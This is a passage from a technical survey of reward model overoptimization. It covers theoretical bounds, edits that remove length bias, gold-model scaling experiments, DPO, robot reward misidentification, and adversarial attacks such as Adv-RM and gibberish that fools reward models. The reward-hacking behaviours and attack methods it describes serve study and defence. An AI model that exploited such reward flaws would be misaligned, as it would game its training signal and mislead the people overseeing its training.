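as the policy moves away from the start. With $M = 1$, a KL divergence of 0.02 allows the gap to grow by 0.1. At 1.8, roughly the value for best-of-16, the allowance is 0.95, almost the whole range. It is a worst case, and the actual damage depends on where the errors are. Wahi gives an example with three outputs, one of them overrated. A set of policies that reaches a KL divergence of 0.28 by moving away from the overrated output has a smaller maximum gap than a set that reaches only 0.013 by moving towards it.

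The remaining option is to abandon the fixed dataset and collect data on the policy's behavior as it is optimized. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves bounds on total regret when feedback covers the behavior of both the starting policy and the currently optimized one. The proof assumes that the reward is linear in known features, that both policies could still be optimal given the data so far, and that comparing them is about as informative as the best comparison available.

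### Removing one feature

So far the error has been a single lump. Lamparth and colleagues study what happens when someone edits a reward model to remove one known bias. They describe each response by a list of measured features $\Phi = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K)$, such as length and confidence, and approximate the score by a weighted sum of them on the audit distribution. The weights are what they call the linear reliance:

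$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{aud}}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{aud}}[\Phi\, r]$$

These are the coefficients of an ordinary least-squares regression without an intercept. The standard way to remove feature $i$ is to subtract its term:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

On the audit distribution, the edited score's reliance on feature $i$ is exactly zero, and its reliance on everything else is unchanged. The framework also covers any other correction that reduces the size of $g_i$, including Huang and colleagues' fitted length curve and Fein and colleagues' activation edit.

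A reliance of zero is much weaker than invariance. Suppose a reward model adds the square of a response's length, measured in standard deviations from the audit average. Very long and very short responses both gain, so if lengths are normally distributed, the linear reliance on length is zero and the edit subtracts nothing. But among responses that average one standard deviation longer, the reliance is 2, so a policy that has started to write long responses gets more reward for writing longer ones. Here the invariance itself breaks, which can happen only if the score is nonlinear in the features, as real scores are.

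To classify the outcome of an edit, Lamparth and colleagues compare two optimized policies, one trained on the original score and one on the edited score, with the same $\beta$ and the same starting policy. The label depends on how the averages differ between the two policies:

| True reward | No other nuisance feature changes | At least one other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
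| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They add a label for edits whose outcome depends on the choice of audit set. In a simulation with a squared length term, they changed only the average length in the audit set. When the average was zero, the edit subtracted 1.0 per unit of length, and the result was harmful substitution. When the average was 1.5 standard deviations lower, the estimated reliance on length was −1.4, so the edit meant to remove that reliance added a reward for length instead. True reward rose because length happened to correlate with quality in the starting policy, and the label changed to contaminated success.

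This scheme has two drawbacks. First, the table omits the removed feature, so if length invariance breaks on the policy's responses and quality falls as a result, the case can be classified as overcorrection. Distinguishing the two requires the direct padding test described earlier. Second, any change in another nuisance feature counts as redirection, whatever its direction. A policy that becomes less overconfident after a length correction is therefore classified as redirected onto confidence.

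### The same edit with two starting policies

A small example shows the role of the starting policy. Each response has a length and a confidence, which are measured as deviations from the average and have variance 1. The starting policy is a normal distribution in which the two have correlation $\rho$. The reward model gives weight 1 to length and 0.5 to confidence, and $\beta = 1$.

For a linear score with weights $c$ and a normal starting policy with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the KL-regularized optimum is also normal, with the same covariance and its mean shifted to $\Sigma c/\beta$. Each feature's mean therefore shifts by its own weight plus a contribution from every feature correlated with it. Mean confidence shifts by $0.5 + \rho$ under the original score and by 0.5 after the length weight is removed.

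If $\rho = -0.5$, removing the reward for length raises the shift in confidence from 0 to 0.5. Longer responses were less confident in the starting policy, so the reward for length had been cancelling the reward for confidence. If $\rho = +0.5$, the same edit to the same reward model lowers the shift from 1.0 to 0.5, because the reward for length had also been increasing confidence.

Average length is misleading here. It changes by −0.25 in the first case and +0.25 in the second, even though the edited score does not depend on length, only because length is correlated with confidence.

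The edit also shrinks the score, which weakens optimization at a fixed $\beta$. Dividing scores by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, undoes this and changes the results.

| Correlation in the starting policy | Shift in confidence, raw scores: before → after | Shift in confidence, scores divided by their standard deviation: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 → 0.5 | 0 → 1.0 |
| +0.5 | 1.0 → 0.5 | 0.76 → 1.0 |

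Confidence now rises in both cases because it is the only term left in the score and the division restores the score to its original scale. In a real reward model, some of that increase would go to quality instead. An edit can also make the scores larger. In a three-feature example from Lamparth and colleagues, removing length raises the average squared score from 1.25 to 2 because length had been partly cancelling the other terms.

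Lamparth and colleagues argue that length and confidence are negatively correlated, since a length penalty discourages hedging and reward models treat unhedged text as confident. They did measure the correlation between length and sycophancy, which was also negative. In 14,375 responses from eight models to people who asked whether they had behaved badly, the responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter. Training for brevity could therefore increase sycophancy, although a correlation across existing responses doesn't establish what training would do.

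### Why no audit score can tell the outcomes apart

The insufficiency theorem of Lamparth and colleagues generalizes this kind of example. For any $\beta > 0$, there are four starting policies that share the same audit distribution, reward model, edit and true reward, but the edit leads to a different outcome for each: success, contaminated success, harmful substitution or overcorrection. Everything measurable on the audit distribution is identical in the four cases, so no score computed there can distinguish them, even if it uses the true reward.

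The proof adds quality as a third feature. True reward is quality alone, while the learned score is length plus confidence plus quality. On the audit distribution the three features are independent with variance 1, so the learned score's reliance on each is 1 and the edited score is confidence plus quality. Each starting policy is a normal distribution over the three features, with mean zero and variances of 1, and confidence and quality are uncorrelated in all of them. The policies differ only in how length correlates with confidence and quality.

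Removing the length weight changes the policy's average confidence by minus the correlation of length with confidence, divided by $\beta$. It changes average quality in the same way. It remains only to choose the correlations, here with $\beta = 1$:

| Length and confidence | Length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
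| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Setting both correlations to zero gives the case of no effect. A technical step cuts off the normal distributions at a large distance so that all scores are bounded.

Confidence falls in both rows where it changes, so the term "substitution" doesn't fit well here. The theorem doesn't depend on whether confidence falls or rises. Replacing the 0.5 in the first column with −0.5 makes confidence rise by the same amount and leaves the audit data unchanged.

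More important for trained invariances, the edited score in this proof is exactly invariant to length on every possible response. In all four cases, it would pass even a test that padded and trimmed every possible text. The theorem therefore shows that an invariance can hold everywhere without determining whether the policy gets better or worse.

The four cases differ in the starting policy, and the audit contains no information about the starting policy, so it can't predict what optimizing that policy will do. Yet people use reward model benchmarks to make this kind of prediction, even though RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench each score a reward model without reference to the policy that someone will later train with it.

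The proof requires the audit distribution to differ from the starting policy's. If the two are the same and $\beta$ is known, weighting each audit response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ gives an estimate of the optimized policy's averages without any training. This estimate becomes less reliable the harder the policy is optimized, which corresponds to a smaller $\beta$. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, 5,970 responses have an effective sample size of about 2,200 when $\beta = 1$, but only about one when $\beta = 1/3$.

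### What is enough

In the matching theorem, Lamparth and colleagues prove that one set of measurements always identifies the outcome. It consists of the audit data and the responses of the two optimized policies (before and after the edit), with the true reward and all the nuisance features recorded on them.

The proof is short because these quantities define the outcomes. The change in true reward and the changes in the features are differences between averages over the two policies' responses. Once those averages are known, the table gives the label. The theorem is close to true by definition, and it is mainly useful as a list of what to measure. None of the 30 published works on bias mitigation that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reports everything on that list.

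The assumptions are as follows:

- Rewards and features are bounded on the starting policy's responses and have finite variance on the audit distribution.
- No feature is an exact combination of the others.
- For nearly every audit response, some other response matches it on all features but one. This can fail for ordinary features, since a three-word answer can't contain forty exclamation marks.
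- Each policy is the exact optimum of the KL-regularized objective for single responses. PPO and GRPO only approximate it.
- Someone has measured the true reward and has listed the nuisance features.

The last of these is by far the hardest to meet. In practice the true reward is another imperfect measurement, such as accuracy on factual questions, and the list of features is never complete. The definitions also use only averages, so a policy that became much more confident on half of its prompts and less confident by the same amount on the other half would show no drift.

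### What the proofs leave open

These results all concern what can happen. Fluri et al. and Lamparth et al. construct cases in which a good audit precedes a bad outcome, but neither construction shows how common such cases are among real reward models and policies. The bad outcome requires both a rare response that the reward model overrates and a training run that finds it.

The outcome labels also don't help much in estimating how often each outcome occurs. In the normal model, clean success requires a correlation of exactly zero between length and confidence, whereas contaminated success and harmful substitution each cover a range of correlations. Taken literally, this means almost no correction would count as clean. Lamparth and colleagues therefore ignore changes smaller than the statistical noise. But noise shrinks as experiments grow, so in a large enough study, a drift too small to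 matter would count as "substitution". They also mention a threshold based on effect size, which seems better for judging whether a correction was worth making.

Only experiments can show how often these failures occur, and the most directly relevant ones give mixed results. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared reward models by scoring the policies trained on them with a known true reward. A reward model's accuracy on the policy-training prompts predicted policy quality better than its accuracy on RewardBench 2, which was negatively correlated with policy quality. This fits the theory, but the two accuracy measures used different prompts as well as different responses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of optimization.

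By contrast, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, against a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct, and checked all 25,600 samples in each run against an answer key. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and the gap between the two stayed flat throughout training. Responses grew longer without any rise in reward. The questions had definite right answers, so the policy had less room to exploit the judge than it would on open-ended writing. Still, the policy moved to answers that the judge hadn't seen during calibration, and the judge's estimates stayed reliable.

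## Experiments with a known true reward

Open-ended writing has no single correct answer to check against, and paying people to grade thousands of responses at every stage of optimization is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaces the human graders with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores count as the true reward. The gold model labels pairs of responses, and a smaller proxy reward model learns from the labels. Best-of-n or reinforcement learning then optimizes against the proxy. Because the gold model can score any response, the experimenters can track the true reward throughout.

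Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and their proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher, and a tenth of the pairs served as a test set. The gold model is usually much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this size difference imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. Researchers have since used the same design to test ensembles and adversarial training.

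### The rise and fall of the gold score

Gao and colleagues measure how far a policy has moved by $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. The square root makes sense because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance: moving the mean of a normal distribution twice as far quadruples it. With the starting policy's gold score set to zero, the average gold score after best-of-n followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

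and after reinforcement learning it followed

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that depend on the reward model and its data. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the price of KL divergence in the RLHF objective.) The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ with a height of $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, it peaks at $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 147 samples:

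| Samples, $n$ | KL divergence | $d$ | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the gain comes from the first 16 samples, and the decline after the peak is slow. The proxy score rises throughout, roughly in proportion to $d$.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1000$, and it still predicted the gold scores well when they tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$. Curves of this kind are rarely tested beyond the range of data used to choose them.

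The reinforcement learning curve peaks where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak and to decline from it, so a given KL divergence does not mean the same amount of optimization for both methods. They look much more alike when compared at the same proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher gold peak. (Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier.)

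These smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and the curve for a single prompt can be erratic. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and the proxy was a small reward model with 12 million parameters. The best of 10 samples by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which had a slightly higher gold score than the sponge.

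Independent, normally distributed errors would slow the gold score's rise but not reverse it, so its fall requires a different kind of error. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to the proxy failing on responses unlike its training data, and they give length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy learns that longer is better without limit, and the policy eventually writes answers so long that this is no longer true. In other experiments, they had seen optimized policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better. They did not measure which features caused the decline in these runs, so we can't tell from the curves whether it came from a growing preference for length or some other error.

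### Larger reward models and more data

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so policies optimized against them reached higher gold scores, and those scores fell less under further optimization. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started with a higher gold score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

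More data also helped, above a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. Below it, proxies of every size barely beat a coin flip. Repetition was no substitute for new comparisons. Four passes through 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.684, against 0.686 for one pass, while one pass through 8,000 gave 0.655. (A coin flip gives 0.693.)

How much further can a policy usefully move when the reward model has more data? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, work this out for an idealized case. Every possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, they prove that no procedure can raise the expected true reward by more than

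$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The limit from $K$ is the square-root law that appeared earlier in Mroueh's work. The limit from $M$ arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so a policy can at most choose the best of those $2pM$, and the largest of $N$ normal draws grows like $\sqrt{2\log N}$.

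Increasing the KL divergence beyond about $\log(pM)$ therefore gains nothing. Doubling the data raises this limit by $\log 2$, or 0.69, and doubling $n$ in best-of-n increases the KL divergence by about the same amount once $n$ is large. So the useful number of samples can grow at most in proportion to the number of comparisons. It may grow more slowly, since the gain that Aouad and colleagues prove achievable has $\log(p\sqrt{2M})$ in place of $\log(1+2pM)$. Either way, more data helps little. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the upper bound on the gain by only 37% if every response is relevant to every prompt.

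They tested the predicted dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$. A curve in $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, but $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit the larger proxies better. The pattern held when a third of the labels were flipped at random.

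This theory describes well how gains scale, but it doesn't set a safe limit for a particular training run because nobody knows $p$. Its bound levels off instead of falling, so it shows that extra optimization is useless but not that it is harmful. The theory also treats each response's reward as independent, so it can't represent the effect of shared features such as length or flattery. Real reward models score unfamiliar responses by the features they share with familiar ones, which lets them generalize but also leads them to rely on nuisance features.

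### Test accuracy and the policies that result

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, proxy reward models with the same test loss did about equally well under best-of-1,000 sampling, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. Gao and colleagues call the evidence for this weak, but if it held generally, loss on a fixed test set would be a decent guide to how well a reward model holds up under optimization.

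Higher accuracy on a fixed test set does not seem to predict a better policy when the reward models differ in how they were trained. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used language models as judges that read two stories and choose the better one. Some judges gave only a verdict, and others reasoned first. A gold model with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes, supplied the labels. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed test set. But when the judges were used to train policies, the verdict-only judges produced the policy with the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. The average gap was 126 Elo points, or about two wins in three comparisons.

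Within a single training run, a reasoning judge with 79.2% test accuracy also trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%. The experiment shows that a better test score can go with a worse policy. It doesn't show that reasoning caused the problem, because the two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as answer format. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reached a similar but milder conclusion. It found a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance, and different outcomes for reward models of similar accuracy.

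The effect of policy size may not be general either. With a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, the largest policy peaked at about step 130, while a policy half its size peaked at about step 320. A stronger policy may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but Raychev and colleagues did not establish that this caused the earlier peak.

### Correcting for length without a separate reward model

Direct alignment methods train the policy on preference pairs without fitting a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). It turns the closed-form solution of the RLHF objective around, so that the policy's own probabilities define an implicit reward:

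$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Training fits this reward to the preference pairs with the same loss as an ordinary reward model. (The term $Z(x)$ drops out because both responses answer the same prompt.)

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO leads to overoptimization, even though standard DPO never samples new responses during training. They trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. With loose limits on KL divergence, the best policy often appeared after only a quarter of one pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning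 fitted the win rates well, but so did a parabola in $d$, so the fits don't favor either formula.

A small example shows how a fixed dataset can allow this. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the starting policy gives A and B equal probability. The data contain two comparisons of A and B, one favoring each. The loss is smallest whenever A and B have equal implicit rewards, whatever their level. A policy that splits its probability equally between A and B reaches the minimum, but so does one that gives each the same tiny probability and puts the rest on C, which appears nowhere in the data.

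Rafailov and colleagues ran the experiment most relevant to trained invariances, adding a length correction to the training objective of a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The correction changed the relation between KL divergence and win rate, but it did not relieve overoptimization and may have made it worse. At low KL divergence, the corrected model had a lower raw win rate than the uncorrected one, though it did better once the comparison adjusted for length.

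Rafailov and colleagues also measured how well length explained the implicit reward. It explained more of the reward for weaker models and for policies that had stayed close to the starting policy. But win rates fell among policies that had moved far away. If length were the main cause of the decline, we would expect it to explain more of the reward for those policies. This suggests that some other error was the main cause, which would make this a case of the third outcome, in which the correction works but the policy still gets worse. The evidence is indirect because they did not pad the policies' summaries and rescore them. GPT-4 win rates, which stand in for the true reward here, may themselves favor longer text.

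### Removing the nuisance feature from the input

The clearest evidence comes from simulated robots, where the true reward is a formula. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues studied tasks that included moving a two-jointed arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They took a policy trained on the true reward and mixed in different amounts of random action, which gave 324 recordings ranging from expert to very poor. They then used the true reward to compare every pair of recordings, which gave 52,326 preferences. A small neural network learned a reward from these preferences, and a new policy trained on the learned reward for a million steps.

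| Task | Reward model's test accuracy, % | Success when trained on the learned reward, % | Success when trained on the true reward, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6 | 10.0 | 82.7 |
| Feeding | 97.6 | 60.3 | 99.0 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8 | 1.3 | 97.0 |

Under the learned reward in Reacher, the failed policy scored 45.0, while the policy trained on the true reward scored only 3.4. The failure therefore came from the learned reward, not the reinforcement learning. The failed policy earned its high score by folding the arm and spinning it very fast.

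Reacher's true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used, not on joint speed. But fast movement correlated slightly with high reward in the recordings, so the network learned to give slightly more reward for speed. Suppose it added 0.01 points per unit of speed. Between recordings whose speeds differ by 10 units, that makes a difference of 0.1 points, which rarely changes their ranking. An arm spinning at 1,000 units would gain 10 points. The test set contained no such arm, so the network's test accuracy could stay high.

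More data did not solve this. When the number of comparisons in Reacher increased from 780 to 52,326, test accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the policy's average true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7. The success rate rose only from 4% to 10%. Tien and colleagues also measured the distance between learned and true rewards with EPIC, a metric that ignores differences that can't affect the best policy. In one case, a larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the training data (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the states that the policies visited (0.707 against 0.598).

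Then they removed the distractors, the inputs not used to compute the true reward. In Reacher, these were 8 of the 13 inputs: the joint angles (as sines and cosines), the joint speeds and the target's coordinates. Performance improved drastically, and it was worse the more distractors they left in.

Removing an input is stronger than training a network to ignore it. Write the learned reward as $\hat r(u, z)$, where $z$ is joint speed and $u$ is everything else. Training can push the network towards $\hat r(u,z) = \hat r(u,z')$ on the states in its dataset. For an arm spinning faster than any in the recordings, the training data place no constraint on the result. A network that never receives $z$ satisfies the equation for every state, including states that only an optimized policy would reach. (It can still reward something correlated with speed, such as a particular pattern of torque, but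 changing the speed input alone can't change the score.)

Tien and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of how much a perfect invariance could help, which depends on the task. In Reacher, it fixed most of the problem. In the feeding task, the reward was exactly invariant to every distractor, but this did not help because the main error involved an input that the reward model needs. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller absolute distance. The signed distance keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot learned to move the spoon behind the person's head.

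Itch scratching was even harder. The policy failed to scratch even with more data, a larger network, perfect labels and no distractors. It improved greatly only when the reward model received an extra input indicating whether a scratch had happened.

Tien and colleagues found an exception in Half Cheetah, a running task whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. There, the reward models trained on the two larger datasets roughly matched the true reward on which policy was better. They also retrained the Reacher reward model for 50 rounds on the latest policy's behavior, but the problem remained. By contrast, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) found that overoptimization tends to decrease over successive rounds in language-model simulations.

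Length can't be removed from the input of a reward model that reads the whole response, so for text the invariance has to come from training or from an edit to the score, both of which are weaker than removing the input. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) tested a trained invariance on robots. The robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, but in the training data for each task the larger cube always had the same color. Each preference came with a reason, "the cube is larger". A frozen language model turned the reason into a direction $\psi$, and the method split the reward model's internal summary of each recording into a part along $\psi$ and a remainder. One loss term made the part along $\psi$ account for the preference, and another pushed the remainder to contribute equally to the scores of both recordings in a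 pair.

When Hwang and colleagues swapped the colors, an ordinary reward model was 54% accurate on the task of picking up a cube, while their method, trained on two tasks, was 82% accurate. With camera images as input, the figures were 17% and 71%. Policies trained on the new rewards also succeeded more often than those trained on the ordinary ones. This is good evidence that a trained invariance can survive a known change in the data, but much weaker evidence about search, because the policies learned from a fixed set of recordings. They could not search for strange states that the reward model overrates, so a behavior like spinning the arm could have caused a problem only if it was already in the recordings.

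### When the gold model has the same bias

One weakness of the language-model experiments, which the robot experiments avoid, is that the gold model is itself a learned reward model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. If the gold model scores padded answers higher, the experiment doesn't count it as an error when a proxy does the same.

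A gold score that rewards length can make a successful invariance look like a failure. Suppose the gold score is quality plus half of length, where quality and length are independent with variance 1 under the starting policy. In the normal model from the theory section, with a KL penalty coefficient of 1, a proxy that copies the gold score raises average quality by 1 and average length by 0.5, for a gold gain of 1.25. A proxy trained to ignore length also raises quality by 1 but leaves length unchanged, for a gold gain of 1. The invariant proxy's gold gain is 20% smaller, although its answers are just as good and have no added padding.

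A bias shared by the training judge and the gold model can also hide reward hacking. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, 94% of the best policy's stories began with the same line, which few readers would want, yet the gold model still rated that policy highly. A different and much larger model compared stories from policies trained by the two kinds of judge, and it chose those from policies trained by verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, barely more than half. The gold model was itself a verdict-only judge from the same family of models, so part of the verdict-only judges' advantage in its ratings may have come from shared biases.

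None of the experiments described here that used a learned gold model trained a reward model to ignore a nuisance feature such as length. A fair test of such an invariance would need training labels that favor the feature and a gold score that doesn't depend on it. If the gold score also favored length, the proxy could score worse for ignoring it, even though its developers wanted it to.

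## Attacks that search directly for responses a reward model overrates

A gold model can measure the damage from optimization, but only through the errors that a particular training run happens to find. Attacks instead search directly for responses that a reward model scores highly but people would reject, even if no ordinary policy would write them.

The simplest attack is a fixed collection of bad responses. *HARVE* (2026) introduces RewardHackBench, which pairs good answers with hacked ones, and uses it to test eight open reward models. Depending on the model, the good answer was preferred in 68% to 84% of pairs on average, but some hacks worked far better than others. When the hack removed hedges, one reward model preferred the good answer only 21% of the time.

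TextFooler and StyleAdv edit an existing answer automatically, trying many variants and keeping those that move the score most. TextFooler swaps words for synonyms, while StyleAdv has a language model rewrite the answer in another style, such as Biblical prose. Neither learns anything from one prompt that helps with the next. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, start from a response that annotators rejected, score 256 edited versions at each step, keep the best 16 and repeat for up to 512 steps. They warn that models can look misleadingly robust when the search is shorter.

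### A policy trained to attack

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* replaces the edits with a policy that learns to attack. The method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models: the target $r_1$ and a second model $r_2$, both scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Reinforcement learning then trains the attacker to maximize

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ r_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

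The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that the target gives to the starting policy's responses to the same prompt. The weight $\lambda$ was between 8 and 12 in the experiments, and $C$ is a large constant that punishes the attacker for falling below the threshold. (The paper lists $C$ as −25, which would reward failure if put into this formula, so the sign is presumably a slip.)

With $\lambda = 10$, $T = 0$ and $C = 25$, three imaginary responses would earn the following:

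| Response | Target's score | Second model's score | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.5 | 1.2 | −10.5 |
| Answer with gibberish in the middle | 0.5 | −2.0 | 20.5 |
| Answer that both models dislike | −1.0 | −2.0 | −26.0 |

The attacker gets more reward for the gibberish than for the good answer, although the target scores the gibberish a full point lower. Once a response clears the threshold, nearly all of the attacker's reward comes from the second model giving it a low score.

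Both parts of the formula were necessary. Without the threshold, the attack never succeeded, presumably because the attacker could write text that both models scored badly. With equal weights on the two models, the success rate fell from 93% to 16%. An attacker with equal weights can do well under the formula with a response that both models score highly, as long as the target scores it much higher, and such a response may well be good.

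The method treats disagreement between reward models as a sign of low quality, but this holds only when the disagreement is large. The correlation between disagreement and the gold score was −0.05 on the starting policy's responses and −0.70 on the attacker's.

### What counts as a successful attack

An attack produces a response $y_1$, which the experimenters compare with an ordinary response $y_2$. The standard criterion is that the target and the true reward disagree about which is better:

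$$r_1(x,y_1) > r_1(x,y_2) \quad\text{and}\quad r_{\text{gold}}(x,y_1) < r_{\text{gold}}(x,y_2).$$

Two similar responses can meet this criterion by chance, so the synthetic experiments also used a stricter one. The attack's target score must be above the starting policy's average target score, and its gold score must be more than 1.96 standard deviations below the policy's average gold score. If gold scores are normally distributed, this puts the attack among the worst 2.5% of the policy's responses.

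In the synthetic test, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores. The target and the second model were 8-billion-parameter models that saw the same training data in different orders. On 128 test prompts, the results were as follows:

| Attack | Standard success, % | Strict success, % |
|---|---|---|
| StyleAdv | 0 | 0 |
| TextFooler | 18.8 | 0 |
| Ordinary policy, overoptimized | 7.6 | 1.3 |
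| Adv-RM | 100 | 100 |

The edits failed despite having at least 50 tries per prompt, compared with Adv-RM's four. Some of this gap comes from the strict criterion. TextFooler changes only a few words of a decent answer, so it can hardly produce one of the worst responses, even when the target overrates the result. Fifty tries is also few compared with the search that Tamber and colleagues ran. The 1.3% for the overoptimized policy is more surprising, because that policy had trained for three times as long as was best for its quality. Its responses were often still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting.

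The same method worked on three of the highest-ranked reward models at the time. Four annotators checked 50 samples per method using the standard criterion, without knowing which method had produced each response.

| Target | TextFooler, % | Overoptimized policy, % | Adv-RM, % | Flaw that Adv-RM found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20 | 20 | 100 | High scores for repeating the prompt |
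| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 13 | 24 | 83 | High scores despite gibberish inside a long text |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18 | 18 | 79 | High scores for text without punctuation |

Language models acting as judges mostly agreed with the annotators, except that Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model. The attacks may have worked on that judge too, since both models belong to the Llama family.

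In two of these three cases, the reward model was too insensitive to lower its score for an obvious defect. None of the three flaws is a preference for length or flattery, and training the reward model to ignore length would not make it more sensitive to defects. A policy that exploited this insensitivity would produce the third outcome, in which the invariance holds but quality still falls.

Attacks transferred only weakly to and from the Skywork model and not at all between the two Nemotron models. The method partly guarantees this result, so it is weak evidence that reward models share few flaws. When the target was Skywork or the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron, the second model was the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron, and the attacker lost reward for any response that also fooled that model.

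### Attacks without a second reward model

Adv-RM cannot find flaws that both reward models share, as its developers acknowledge. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue that it therefore misses many of the flaws that matter most, such as sycophancy, because reward models trained on similar preferences learn similar biases. Their attacker earns the target reward model's score plus a bonus for evading a detector, which uses the target's internal activations to estimate whether a response is genuine. The detector keeps learning as the attacker changes, and a KL penalty keeps the attacker's text close to normal language. An attacker trained only to game coding tests also became 22.5% more sycophantic.

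*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) dropped both the second model and the KL penalty. The attacker is rewarded only with the target's score. A fixed scrambling of the vocabulary replaces every token the attacker writes with a different one before the target scores the text. The attacker can therefore write fluently and still explore text that no language model would normally produce.

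The target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. GPT-5's answers averaged a reward of 17.5. Before training, the scrambled responses averaged −18.2, and random strings of tokens averaged −3.4. After training, the scrambled responses averaged 43.8, and all 800 outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. They consisted of repeated code terms and fragments of several languages. The reward model doesn't overrate gibberish in general, so a test on random gibberish would not have revealed this flaw.

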